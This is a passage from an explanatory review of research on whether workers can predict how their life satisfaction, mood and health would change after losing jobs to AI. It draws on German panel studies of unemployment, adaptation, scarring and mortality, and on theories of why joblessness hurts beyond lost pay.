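# How well can workers forecast the wellbeing effects of AI-driven job displacement?

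## What exactly would a worker have to forecast?

Affective forecasting is the prediction of one's own future feelings. Psychologists study it by asking people how they expect to feel after an event, then checking how they, or others who went through it, actually felt. Economists have a largely separate literature on job loss and wellbeing, much of it based on surveys of the same people year after year. Both literatures bear on whether workers can predict how they would feel a month, a year and five years after losing their jobs to artificial intelligence (AI), which is now a practical question. The answer affects whether workers prepare sensibly and how much help they would need.

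A claims handler at an insurance company reads accident reports and decides what to pay. If a researcher asked her how satisfied she would be with her life five years after her employer gave that work to an AI system, she could probably name a number within seconds, but the answer depends on many things.

### The chance, the circumstances and the feelings

A worker would have to estimate how likely she is to lose her job. She can skip this step when a researcher asks how she would feel if she lost it, but not when she is deciding whether to save or retrain. She would also have to predict how long she would be out of work, what her next job would be, and what it would pay. Finally, she would have to predict how she would feel while living in those circumstances, which may differ from how she feels when she imagines them.

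Odermatt and Stutzer (2015), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, separate circumstances from feelings for people who have already lost their jobs. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that workers like the claims handler rate their life satisfaction at 7 out of 10 when they have a job. Without one, they rate it at 5 at first and 6 by the fifth year, because people partly get used to joblessness. Five years after the loss, 60% are back in work, so the average rating is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6, or 6.6. Three forecasters all wrongly expect the rating without a job to stay at 5.

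| Forecaster | Expected chance of having work in year five | Forecast | Forecast error (forecast minus average outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about work | 60% | 6.2 | −0.4 |
| Too hopeful about work | 80% | 6.6 | 0 |
| Too gloomy about work | 40% | 5.8 | −0.8 |

The over-hopeful forecaster gets the right answer from two mistakes that cancel. For the gloomy one, the mistakes add up. In Odermatt and Stutzer's notation, with a horizon of five years, the error is:

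error = α[U(x, S₀) − U(x, S₅)] + (β′ − β)U(Δx, S₅) + αβ′[U(Δx, S₀) − U(Δx, S₅)]

U is wellbeing, x is being jobless, and Δx is the change from joblessness to a job. S is a worker's tastes and reactions, either now (S₀) or in five years (S₅). β′ is the chance she gives herself of finding work. β is the actual outcome, 1 if she finds work and 0 if she doesn't. For a group, β is the share who find work. α is the share of her own adjustment that she doesn't foresee, from 0 (she foresees all of it) to 1 (she foresees none). α is 1 throughout the table.

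For the gloomy forecaster, the three terms are −1, −0.2 and +0.4. The −1 is the adjustment to joblessness that she fails to foresee, and the −0.2 is her undue pessimism about finding work. The +0.4 is the amount by which she overestimates the relief a new job would bring, multiplied by the 40% chance she gives herself of finding one. She overestimates that relief because she thinks joblessness will still hurt as much in year five.

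Luck complicates any test of such forecasts. A worker who knew all the true figures would forecast 6.6 and then end up at either 7 or 6, so her forecast would be wrong even though she made no mistake. Averaging over many people removes this problem only if the average includes everyone. Among those who stay jobless, even perfect forecasters look too hopeful by 0.6 of a point. The over-hopeful forecaster in the table also looks too hopeful in this group, although she is too gloomy about how joblessness feels.

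Odermatt and Stutzer make use of this. People who are still jobless after five years cannot have been too pessimistic about finding work. If their wellbeing forecasts were nevertheless too low, a likely reason is that they did not foresee adjusting to unemployment. If their forecasts were too high, much less can be inferred about how well they predicted their feelings, because they may have wrongly expected to find a job while also underestimating how good they would feel without one.

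A wrong estimate of the chance of losing the job can hide just as much. Suppose the true chance is 20% and workers who keep their jobs stay at 7, so the average outcome for all workers is 6.92. If the gloomiest forecaster in the table puts her own risk at only 10%, she will predict 6.88 when a survey asks how satisfied she will be in five years. Her prediction is within 0.04 of the average, even though she is wrong by 0.8 about what losing the job would do to her.

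### Displacement, unemployment and three meanings of "feel"

Displacement is losing a job because the employer no longer needs the person's work, not because of the person's conduct or choice. The official American count, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), covers employees aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. None of these reasons is specific to technology, so the claims handler would probably be counted under abolished positions. The count leaves out the self-employed, including a freelance translator who loses every client to a machine.

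Not everyone without a job counts as unemployed. *Unemployment rate*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines unemployed people as those who have no job, are available for work and have taken specific steps to find it in the previous four weeks. Someone who stops looking is no longer counted. Displacement may or may not lead to unemployment. Of the 3.3 million Americans displaced in 2023–2025 from jobs they had held for at least three years, 66.1% had work again in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% were neither working nor looking. A study of the unemployed therefore covers only some displaced workers, and it also includes people who became unemployed in other ways.

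"How would you feel?" also combines several questions. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) distinguishes how a person judges her life from the emotions she feels and from her sense that what she does has meaning. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people without paid work, makes similar distinctions and notes that these dimensions overlap but often respond differently to events.

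Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life. The standard question, in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 to 10. Affective wellbeing is how often and how strongly a person feels pleasant and unpleasant emotions from day to day. Interviewers measure it by asking how much of the previous day the person felt happy, worried, calm or sad. That day may have been unusual, so the OECD advises against using these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. To measure purpose, interviewers ask how far people feel that the things they do in life are worthwhile.

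The claims handler could be right about one measure of wellbeing and wrong about another. She might correctly expect calmer mornings without a queue of angry policyholders, but not foresee how poorly she would rate her life as a whole. A fair test has to compare her forecast of each measure with her later score on that measure.

### Comparing people with their earlier selves

Clark, Diener and colleagues point out in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008) that relatively unhappy people are more likely to become unemployed in the first place. Comparing people who have jobs with people who don't can therefore overstate how much unemployment lowers wellbeing. For example, a man who has always rated his life at 6 might drop to 5 when he loses his job, while a colleague who has always rated hers at 8 keeps her job. He is now 3 points below her, but only 1 point of that gap came from losing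 his job.

A panel study makes the second comparison possible because it questions the same people repeatedly over years. Much of the evidence on job loss comes from one such study, the German Socio-Economic Panel, which began in 1984. The analysis gives each person their own baseline (a "fixed effect"), which removes lasting differences between cheerful and gloomy people. Clark and colleagues then estimate a separate effect for people who have been unemployed for less than a year, for one to two years, and so on up to five years or more. The later estimates will shrink towards zero if people get used to unemployment, and will be about as negative as the first if they don't.

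A worker who sees a layoff coming may already be unhappy the year before, so measuring from that year could make the drop in wellbeing look too small. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore use ratings from at least three years before the event.

Panels have weaknesses too. Some people stop answering, so their later wellbeing is unknown. A fixed effect also doesn't control for an illness that begins in the same year as the redundancy, unless the analysis accounts for health separately. The method also assumes that people keep using the scale in the same way. If an unemployed man gradually starts to rate as a 5 what he once rated as a 4, he will seem to have adjusted when only his use of the scale has changed.

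### Adaptation, recovery and scarring

Suppose the claims handler's wellbeing falls from 7 to 5 after she loses her job and is back up to 6.5 three years later. She may have found another job, or she may still be jobless and have got used to it. Both cases count as recovery, which means any return of wellbeing towards its earlier level. The second is also adaptation, the fading of an event's effect while the new circumstances persist.

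The curve of life satisfaction after job loss depends on whether researchers follow only people who remain unemployed or everyone who entered unemployment. Clark and colleagues follow those who remain unemployed, because they want to isolate adaptation. They say that following everyone is equally valid, but that it shows more recovery because it mixes adaptation with the jump in satisfaction from finding a new job. The curve for everyone is arguably more relevant to a worker wondering how she will be in five years, since she doesn't know in advance whether she will stay unemployed.

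Scarring is a loss of wellbeing that remains after an unemployed person is back in work. If the claims handler has a new job and her rating stays at 6.5, the missing half point may be scarring. It could also reflect a worse job, so studies of scarring need information about the new work as well as whether the person has any. The table above assumed no scarring, since everyone back in work returned to 7, but a real forecaster would have to predict it too.

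### Who is making the forecast

Most of the confusion about whether people "overestimate" the pain of job loss comes from running together forecasts by different people.

Employed workers forecasting for themselves are in the claims handler's position. Surveys ask them a good deal about their chances and circumstances. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations, which *HouseholdBench* (2026) uses to test language models' predictions, asks people for their chance of losing their current job within 12 months and, if they did, of finding another within three months. Liberty Street Economics (2013), the bank's blog, describes the second as the chance of finding *and accepting* a job, so a worker who expects to be choosy should give a lower figure than one who would take any job. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley,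 Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) asks American workers for the probability that generative AI will cause them to lose their job within two years. Researchers can check these answers against what later happens to employment, but the answers don't forecast how workers will feel.

Evidence on how people predict their feelings comes mainly from psychology, and mostly concerns events other than displacement. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) describes, among other cases, untenured professors predicting how unhappy they would be five years after being denied tenure. Their task is fairly close to the claims handler's, though being denied tenure is a judgment of the person and displacement by a machine need not be. The paper distinguishes whether a future feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant from how strong it will be and how long it will last. Impact bias, the tendency to overestimate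 strength or duration, differs from projection bias, the tendency to assume that future tastes and feelings will resemble present ones more than they will. No known study has asked employed workers for a forecast about losing their jobs to AI and followed them to the outcome, so the evidence has to be extrapolated from other cases.

People who have just lost a job make a different forecast, because they are already experiencing the loss. The German panel includes forecasts from this group. In most years from 1991 to 2004, interviewers asked people how satisfied they were with life and then "how do you think you will feel in five years?", on the same scale. Odermatt and Stutzer compare the answer a person gives at the first interview after becoming unemployed with the same person's life satisfaction rating five years later. The question doesn't mention unemployment, which is an advantage because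 asking about a specific event can lead people to give it more weight in their forecast than they otherwise would. But the answer reflects both the circumstances people expect to be in and how they expect to feel about them. And because the interviews are a year apart, they miss people who lose one job and find another between interviews, so the sample leans towards longer spells of unemployment.

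France's employment service directly asks job seekers how likely they are to find work within 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) draws on these surveys. They test what people already out of work know about their job prospects, but don't cover how they expect to feel.

The public and officials forecast for other people. The Pew Research Center (2026) asks American adults whether AI will mean more or fewer jobs in the country over 20 years, which measures what they expect for the economy. Chan and colleagues cite a poll on whether people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. This is closer to wellbeing, but it is also about people in general. A respondent may well believe that most people would be lost without a job and still expect to cope well herself.

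## How far does wellbeing fall after job loss, and does it recover?

In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. Life satisfaction dropped sharply when people became unemployed and then moved back towards its earlier level, but on average it didn't fully recover, even after people had found new jobs. This only partly fits the set-point theory of wellbeing, which holds that people react to good and bad events and then drift back to their usual level. People who had been unemployed before reacted at least as badly to a new spell as people who hadn't.

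An overall average like this is a poor guide for the claims handler if she is still jobless after two years, because much of the recovery may come from people who found work.

### Staying out of work

Clark and colleagues estimate effects separately for people who are still unemployed (the unemployment columns in the table) and for everyone who had lost a job through a plant closure or a dismissal, whatever happened next (the layoff columns). They used about 131,000 yearly answers from West Germans aged 16 to 60 in the German panel from 1984 to 2003. The figures are effects on life satisfaction, in points on the 0 to 10 scale.

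| Time since the event | Still unemployed, men | Still unemployed, women | Laid off, men | Laid off, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.76 | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| 1–2 years | −0.78 | −0.34 | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| 2–3 years | −0.59 | −0.34 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 3–4 years | −0.67 | −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 4–5 years | −0.85 | −0.34 | −0.11 | 0.18 |
| 5 years or more | −0.52 | −0.15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

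Clark and colleagues compared unemployment with being outside the labour force, so the unemployment columns understate the fall from having a job. Employed men scored 0.23 points above that baseline, and employed women 0.02. A man who went from work to unemployment therefore lost about one point in the first year, and a woman a little over half a point.

A one-point drop is large in this panel. In the same regression, major health problems lowered men's wellbeing by 0.82 of a point, and marital separation lowered it by about 0.62. The death of a spouse also lowered wellbeing by about a point at first, but most of that loss had disappeared after two years. Unemployed men showed no such recovery, and their loss was, if anything, slightly larger in the fifth year than in the first.

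The evidence against adaptation is good for the first two or three years but weak by the fifth. Clark and colleagues had 1,089 observations of men in their first year of unemployment but only 39 of men in their fifth. The 95% confidence interval for the fifth-year group runs from about −1.3 to −0.4, so the loss could have grown, stayed the same or shrunk by nearly half. For women, the fifth-year figure is based on 27 observations, and neither it nor the one below it differs reliably from zero.

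People who remain unemployed are also an unusual group, which could bias the later rows in either direction. In *Scarring*, Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey (1999) found that people whose wellbeing fell most on entering unemployment were less likely to be unemployed a year later. If the worst affected leave early, the average loss among those who remain should shrink even when nobody adapts, which makes the flat figures for men more striking. But Stolove, Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno (2017) point out that people with physical or psychological ailments are more likely to lose their jobs and less likely to get new ones, so the long-term unemployed may be unhappy partly because of those ailments. Clark and colleagues control for health, but only as well as a survey question can measure it.

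Chan and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that the effects of unemployment get worse the longer it lasts, whereas Clark and colleagues find that they stay about the same. Selection may help explain the disagreement. Much of the pooled evidence compares unemployed people with employed people, so a gap that grows with time out of work could mean that unemployment does more damage over time, or just that the people who were worst off to begin with take longest to find work. Clark and colleagues' finding is probably the better guide to what one person would go through.

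### Why people seem to get over a layoff

The layoff and unemployment estimates appear to conflict. A layoff lowers a man's wellbeing by a quarter of a point in the first year and has no measurable effect after the second, and Clark and colleagues could not reject full adaptation to layoffs for either sex. Yet unemployment lowers a man's wellbeing by most of a point for as long as it lasts.

This is because the layoff regression also controls for current employment and household income. Suppose that Anton and Bernd, who both rate their lives at 7, lose their jobs on the same day. Three years later Anton has similar work and is back at 7, while Bernd is unemployed and at 6. Their average has fallen by half a point. But the regression counts Bernd's lost point as an effect of his current unemployment, so it shows no remaining effect of the layoff itself. Anton's recovery doesn't appear in the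 unemployment columns, because he is no longer counted there once he finds work.

"Full adaptation to layoff" therefore means only that a layoff some years ago makes no further difference to wellbeing once researchers account for a person's current job status and income. People who lose their jobs may still have lower wellbeing on average.

Combining the American and German figures gives a rough estimate of the average loss. In the official count of displaced Americans, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% were neither working nor looking for work. If the German results for men applied to them, the unemployed would be down about one point and those outside the labour force 0.23 points, which averages to a loss of only about 0.2 points across all the displaced workers. This estimate is crude because it applies German results to another country and assumes that the new jobs are as good as the old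 ones. Still, it suggests that the loss is likely to be very uneven, with most of these workers close to their old level and nearly one in five about a point below it.

Layoffs are the closest event to displacement in Clark and colleagues' data, but they are only a rough match. "Dismissal" presumably includes some people fired for misconduct. The group also includes people who moved straight into another job and were never unemployed on the day of an interview. This may be one reason why Clark and colleagues found no lasting effect of layoffs on wellbeing, while Lucas and colleagues, using the same panel, found incomplete recovery from unemployment.

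### The first month

Yearly interviews can't show how someone feels a month after losing a job, and they don't separate the effect of the loss from the worry that came before it. Researchers in Germany can reach people before they lose their jobs, because employees who expect to lose them must normally register as jobseekers three months ahead to get full benefits. For *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2022) invited 127,836 people who had registered, most of them during a mass layoff or plant closure. Of these, 1,540 took part, answering questions on a phone app every month for up to two years.

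For their main comparison, Lawes and colleagues took 95 people from mass layoffs and closures who became unemployed between the first and second monthly surveys. The comparison group was 166 people who had registered for the same reasons but kept their old job or went straight to a new one. On a scale of 0 to 100, life satisfaction fell by 4.7 points more among the newly unemployed (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.4), which is roughly half a point on the usual 0 to 10 scale. Satisfaction with household income fell by 7.8 points.

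The half-point drop is smaller than the yearly panel estimate for men, as expected, because everyone in the comparison already knew their job was at risk. Lawes and colleagues therefore measured only the further effect of becoming unemployed, not any wellbeing people had already lost while waiting.

Workers who lost their jobs in layoffs and closures showed no sign of getting used to unemployment over the following months. Hurd, Rohwedder and Tassot describe much the same pattern in *The Impact of Employment Transitions on Subjective Well-Being*. Wellbeing fell in the first month, changed very little in later months, and rose clearly when people found work. A worker's life satisfaction one month after losing her job may therefore be a reasonable guide to her life satisfaction a year after the loss, if she is still unemployed. However, barely 1% of the people invited to the German study took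 part, and those willing to answer a phone app for two years while facing redundancy may cope better or worse than the rest.

### A worse life but not a worse day

On one day each month, Lawes and colleagues also had the app prompt people at six random moments to rate how happy, calm and awake they felt, and to report whether what they were doing had a deeper meaning. Among people affected by mass layoffs and closures, neither these measures nor their sense of purpose in life changed clearly when they became unemployed.

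The comparison of 95 people with 166 is weak evidence for this finding. The confidence interval for happiness runs from a fall of 6.7 points to a rise of 3.2, so happiness could have dropped by as much as life satisfaction without the study detecting it. In a second, more persuasive analysis, Lawes and colleagues compared people's months in work with their months of unemployment, using about 16 monthly surveys from each of more than 1,000 participants. In the first month of unemployment, people who had lost their jobs in layoffs or closures were, if anything, 1.8 points happier than when they had a job, with an interval from −0.5 to 4.0. Their life satisfaction was 4.5 points lower, and their satisfaction with leisure was 5 points higher.

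In *Dissatisfied with life but having a good day* (2010), Knabe and colleagues offered an explanation for how unemployed people can think worse of their lives but have days that are no worse. They asked employed and unemployed people to divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings during each one. As Lawes and colleagues summarise the results, unemployed people felt worse than employed people while doing the same things, which Knabe and colleagues called the saddening effect. But there was also a time-composition effect, in that unemployed people spent more of the day on things people generally enjoy and less on work, which many people don't enjoy.

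Some invented numbers show how having more leisure can fully offset enjoying it less. An employed woman spends 8 of her 16 waking hours at work, where her mood averages 4 out of 10, and the other 8 on leisure, where it averages 6. Her average for the day is 5. An unemployed woman spends 14 hours on leisure, where her mood averages 5.2, and 2 hours applying for jobs, where it averages 3.6. Her average is also 5. She may still rate her life lower than the employed woman does, because when asked to rate it she is likely to compare her circumstances with what she had hoped for.

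The result depends on both how people spend their time and how researchers ask about feelings. *The Emotional Timeline of Unemployment* (von Scheve, Esche and Schupp, 2016) used questions from the German panel about how often people had felt particular emotions. When people became unemployed, they reported sadness and anxiety more often and happiness less often, but these changes didn't last as long as the fall in life satisfaction. According to Lawes and colleagues' account of that study, the increase in sadness was small but persistent, anxiety rose in the first months, happiness dipped after seven to nine months, and anger didn't change. People looking back over several weeks may remember bad periods better than ordinary ones, which might explain why recalled emotions look worse than those recorded on the spot.

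Some studies that avoid long recall do find that mood suffers. Hurd and colleagues report that affective wellbeing and life satisfaction both fell in the first month. Lawes and colleagues describe another study, in which unemployed people were sadder and more often in pain than employed people, but about as happy, stressed and tired. They also summarise a 2012 meta-analysis by Luhmann and colleagues, in which the estimated effects on mood ranged from a fall of more than one standard deviation to a rise of two-thirds of one. The average effect on mood was not statistically different from the effect on life satisfaction.

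Unemployment probably makes people sadder day to day, but in the best month-by-month evidence, life satisfaction falls more than mood. A forecast that treats the two as the same thing is likely to be wrong about at least one of them.

### Does a new job undo the damage?

Most displaced workers find another job, so the five-year forecast depends heavily on scarring. Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey were among the first to look for it, using German data from 1984 to 1994. They calculated what share of the previous three years each person had spent unemployed. They estimated the following chances that a 35-year-old man, married with one child, would rate his life at 8 or higher.

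| | No unemployment in the past three years | Unemployed for 60% of the past three years |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job now | 53% | 34% |
| Unemployed now | 39% | 34% |

The top row is the evidence for scarring. An employed man is much less likely to be highly satisfied if he has recently spent a long time unemployed. The evidence for women was weaker. Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey also saw signs of habituation, because having a job now makes no difference to the chance of high satisfaction for a man with a lot of recent unemployment. But "habituation" overstates this finding, since the gap closes mainly because the employed man's chance falls by about 20 percentage points, and the unemployed man's chance falls too.

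These estimates compare different people, so some of the apparent scarring may reflect lasting differences in temperament. This may also be why Lucas and colleagues, who followed the same people over time, found no sign that past unemployment makes the next spell less painful.

Rauf (2021), in *Getting a Job, Again*, also argues that earlier studies of scarring gave too much weight to long spells of unemployment, measured moves in and out of work inaccurately, often stopped following people too soon and didn't always allow for age. Life satisfaction tends to fall towards middle age (Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey put the low point at around 42), so a man who loses his job at 35 and is less satisfied at 40 might have been less satisfied anyway. Rauf reconstructed the complete month-by-month job histories of prime-age Americans over 17 years and compared their wellbeing with the path it would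 normally follow with age. Within two years of going back to work, their wellbeing had moved back towards that path in every group, regardless of how long they had been unemployed.

A year later, Eberl, Collischon and Wolbring (2022), in *Subjective Well-Being Scarring Through Unemployment*, reached the opposite conclusion using the German panel. They too allowed for different groups being on different paths. They found scars lasting at least five years after re-employment, in men and women and after both short and long spells of unemployment. But most of the scarring came from people who had been unemployed repeatedly.

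Repeated unemployment could produce an average scar that many people don't have. Suppose everyone in a group rated their lives at 7 before losing their jobs five years ago, and all are working today. The 70% who have had steady work since rate their lives at 7 again, while the 30% who have had another spell of unemployment rate theirs at 6. The group average is 6.7, which looks like a scar of 0.3, though most members have none. Second spells are common enough for this to matter. Mlynek, Muehlboeck and Steiber (2025) cite several studies in which unemployment early in a career permanently raised the risk of further unemployment.

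On this reading, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rauf also found that recovery varied somewhat with how stable people's employment was after the job loss. The studies also cover different countries, but that can't fully explain the disagreement, because the American findings conflict with each other. Hurd and colleagues found no scarring, while Cristobal Young's research, as summarised on The Society Pages, suggests that a new job makes up for only about two-thirds of the emotional harm. Lasting insecurity and worse jobs are possible reasons for the rest, according to that summary.

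A worker who moves into steady, comparable work probably recovers most or all of her life satisfaction within a couple of years, while one who keeps losing jobs probably doesn't. If so, the security of the claims handler's next job matters at least as much as how soon she finds it. If she moved into other office work that AI then took over too, she would be in the group with the most lasting harm.

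Some effects of unemployment may last for decades. Clark and Lepinteur (2024), in *I Can't Forget about U*, studied 47,795 retired people over 65 in 29 countries. Those who had ever been unemployed for six months or more scored 0.16 of a standard deviation lower on a measure of quality of life, or about one point on a scale from 12 to 48. Differences in income, health and household explained little of this gap. Retirees' work histories no longer change, so Clark and Lepinteur could not compare people with their earlier selves and controlled for childhood health, school ability and parents' occupations instead. The effect remained when they estimated it using how common unemployment had been among similar people of the same generation. *The scarring effect of unemployment on psychological well-being across Europe*, a 2018 study based on the same survey, also links past unemployment with lower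 life satisfaction after 50, but finds no such link with depression after controlling for individual characteristics.

### Deaths after displacement

Wellbeing surveys leave out people who have died. *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) uses Danish registers that cover the entire population. It follows 33,070 men aged 20 to 60 who were working full time at private firms that closed between 1986 and 2002, and compares them with men at firms that were neither closing nor shrinking. All had steady work histories, and the study weights the comparison group to resemble the displaced men in health and other respects. When an entire workplace closes, a man's own illness or drinking is unlikely to be why he lost his job.

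The displaced men's risk of death was 84% higher than the comparison group's in the year of the closure, 36% higher over years one to four, 17% higher over the first ten years and 10% higher over the first twenty. The excess over twenty years suggests that job loss did more than bring forward deaths that would have happened soon anyway. Suicides and suicide attempts rose steeply in the first three years, and alcohol-related illness and death rose in both the short and the long run. Cancer didn't increase, which supports the method, since there is little reason to expect job loss to cause cancer quickly. Mortality rose more where local unemployment was high.

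These are large relative increases in a small risk. If 3 in every 1,000 such men would otherwise have died that year, an 84% increase means about 2.5 more deaths per 1,000.

Research in other countries broadly supports the finding that mortality rises in the first years after job loss. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50–100% higher than expected in the year after displacement, and still 10–15% higher after 20 years. If such an increase were permanent, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015), a Dutch study, estimates that a sudden firm closure raised older male workers' chance of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points. A Swedish study that Browning and Heinesen discuss found higher mortality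 among men for four years but, unlike the Pennsylvania study, no effect after that.

*Unemployment and Health* (Picchio and Ubaldi, 2022) pooled 327 results from 65 articles and found that unemployment harms health slightly on average. The mortality studies are compatible with this, because a few extra deaths among thousands of workers would barely change an average. But an answer about life satisfaction in five years leaves out the possibility of dying before then. Most of this evidence concerns men who had held secure jobs, so it is only a rough guide to the claims handler's own risk.

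### Who is hit hardest?

People with and without jobs differ in average life satisfaction, but their ratings overlap a good deal. In Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey's example, a newly unemployed man with no other recent unemployment has a 39% chance of rating his life at 8 or higher, compared with 53% if he had a job.

Men lose more wellbeing than women in most of the German evidence, though much of it dates from decades when fewer women had careers like the claims handler's. Clark and Lepinteur found a similar difference in how past unemployment affected retirees. The lasting loss was also larger among better-educated retirees, who had presumably expected more from their working lives, and among those who had been unemployed between the ages of 30 and 50. A mid-career professional might therefore lose more wellbeing than the average unemployed person.

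The way a job ends may matter too. In Lawes and colleagues' comparison, life satisfaction immediately fell by 4.7 points among people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs and closures, and by 2.4 points among people who had registered as jobseekers for other reasons, though the smaller fall could be due to chance. The difference between the groups is too uncertain for a firm conclusion, but it gives no support to the idea that losing a job hurts less when coworkers lose theirs too.

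Hurd and colleagues found that when a husband or wife started or stopped working, their partner's wellbeing changed too.

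## Why does unemployment hurt more than the lost pay explains?

In the simplest economic account, losing a job hurts a worker only through lost pay, and the extra free time should make up for some of that loss. *Happiness and Unemployment* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1995) tested this account on German panel data from 1984 to 1989. It estimated how much a person's life satisfaction falls when they become unemployed but household income stays the same, and how much it changes with income. The first estimate is the non-pecuniary effect of unemployment, the part of the harm that lost income doesn't explain.

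### Splitting the loss

Unemployment lowered men's life satisfaction by 1.08 points with income held constant. The income coefficient was 0.26, and Winkelmann and Winkelmann assumed that an unemployed person's income falls by 40%. Lost pay therefore accounted for 0.26 × 0.4, or about 0.10 points, of the total drop of 1.18 points.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from unemployment at the same income | 1.08 | 0.32 |
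| Income coefficient | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Loss from a 40% fall in income | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Non-pecuniary share of the total | 91% | 73% |

In the discussion paper *Unemployment*, Winkelmann and Winkelmann estimate that 85–93% of the loss of wellbeing from unemployment is non-pecuniary. The published revision, *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), covers only men and assumes that income halves. Its estimates imply a share of about 94%. In the United States, Helliwell and Huang's *New Measures of the Costs of Unemployment* also found that the non-pecuniary harm was several times as large as the harm from lower income.

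The accuracy of these shares depends on the estimated effect of income on wellbeing. If that estimate is too low, too little of the loss is counted as lost pay and too much as non-pecuniary. It may well be too low, because one member of each household reports its income from memory, and random errors in those reports pull the estimate towards zero, especially when the analysis uses only changes from year to year. On the other hand, the 40% is an assumption, and it is probably too high for households with a second earner.

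This matters more for women than for men. If the men's total loss of 1.18 points is right and only its division between lost pay and other causes is in doubt, income would have to matter nearly six times as much as Winkelmann and Winkelmann estimated for lost pay to explain half of the loss. For women, less than a doubling would be enough, so the division of their loss is much less secure.

Rätzel's thesis *The Economics of Happiness* (2009), in a chapter written with Andreas Knabe, gives another reason why the standard method understates the effect of income. People save in good years and draw on savings in bad ones. In the chapter's invented example, a person's income doubles for one year. Satisfaction rises by 0.5 points that year and by 0.3 the next, because the person saves some of the money. A researcher who relates each year's satisfaction only to that year's income will miss the 0.3.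 Similarly, a worker who lives off her savings while unemployed may hardly feel poorer until they run out.

Knabe and Rätzel therefore added each person's average income over all the years in the panel. This halved the estimated non-pecuniary harm for men and more than halved it for women. That harm was still twice the harm from lost pay for men and a third larger for women, so it made up about two-thirds of the total for men and a little under 60% for women. The correction could overstate the effect of income, though. A person's average income doesn't change from year to year, so its effect can only be estimated by comparing different people, and cheerful people may earn more even if the money isn't what makes them cheerful. The non-pecuniary share is probably more than half, but the evidence for 90% is weak.

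Even a perfect split between the pecuniary and non-pecuniary effects of unemployment would count some money troubles as non-pecuniary, because it accounts only for current household income. According to IZA World of Labor's *Unemployment and happiness*, 51.3% of unemployed Germans in 2012 had "great worries" about their finances, compared with 17.3% of people with jobs. A man whose wife's salary still covers the bills may worry about the mortgage he has to renew next year. Winkelmann and Winkelmann's regression would treat that worry as part of the non-pecuniary effect.

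### Jahoda and Fryer

The best-known account of what else people lose comes from the social psychologist Marie Jahoda. In the early 1930s she and her colleagues studied Marienthal, a town near Vienna whose textile factory had closed. People there had unlimited free time but got little pleasure from it. Jahoda later argued that a job supplies five things besides pay: it gives the day a structure, brings regular contact with people outside the family, ties a person to purposes beyond her own, forces her to be active, and gives her status and an identity (quoted in Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2021, *Happiness, Work, and Identity*). She called these the latent benefits of employment, as opposed to the obvious one of earning a living. The claims handler would lose the 8:30 start, lunch with her colleagues, and an easy answer when someone at a party asks what she does.

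The psychologist David Fryer replied in the 1980s that Jahoda portrayed people as too passive. He thought people make plans, try to carry them out, and can organise their own days if they have the means. On his account, unemployment harms them because they are short of money and can't tell what is coming, so they lose control over their lives. If Jahoda is right, an unemployed woman with a secure income would still suffer unless she found a substitute for work, whereas on Fryer's account she should mostly be fine.

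Creed and Macintyre compared the two accounts in 2001. They asked unemployed people about financial strain and each of Jahoda's five benefits, and checked which answers best predicted psychological wellbeing. Financial strain was the strongest predictor, which supports Fryer's account, but some of Jahoda's factors also predicted wellbeing.

This result seems to contradict Winkelmann and Winkelmann, who found that money explained almost nothing, but both can be true if current income matters little and worry about money matters a lot. Financial strain, unlike income, is the feeling of not having enough, and it depends on debts, savings, dependants and how long the money has to last. Causation may also run the other way, since people who already feel low may worry more about the same bank balance.

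Other evidence suggests that insecurity causes much of the harm. When Rätzel and Knabe accounted for how people rated their chances of future work, unemployed women who expected to find a new job easily were no less satisfied than employed women. This supports Fryer's point about the future, although women with good prospects may also differ from other unemployed women in other ways.

Jahoda's five benefits also don't seem to matter equally. Hetschko and colleagues argue that a lack of structure, company or activity should affect how people feel during the day, whereas status and purpose matter mainly when people judge their lives. In Knabe and colleagues' diary survey, unemployed people felt no worse during the day than employed people but rated their lives 2.7 points lower, which suggests that losing status and purpose matters more. This evidence is indirect, and Hetschko and colleagues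 acknowledge that poorer income prospects could also lower people's judgement of their lives without making them feel worse during the day.

An active social life doesn't seem to protect people much either. IZA World of Labor describes a German study that measured how often people saw friends, played sport, volunteered or went to church before they lost their jobs. Those with busier social lives were happier in general, but unemployment lowered their life satisfaction as much as anyone else's.

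### Retiring from unemployment

The effect of status is hard to isolate, because a person who loses a job loses status, pay, routine and colleagues all at once. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) looks at long-term unemployed people who retire. They have no job before or after retiring, so little changes except their status. People expect an able-bodied man of 58 to work, but they don't expect a pensioner to.

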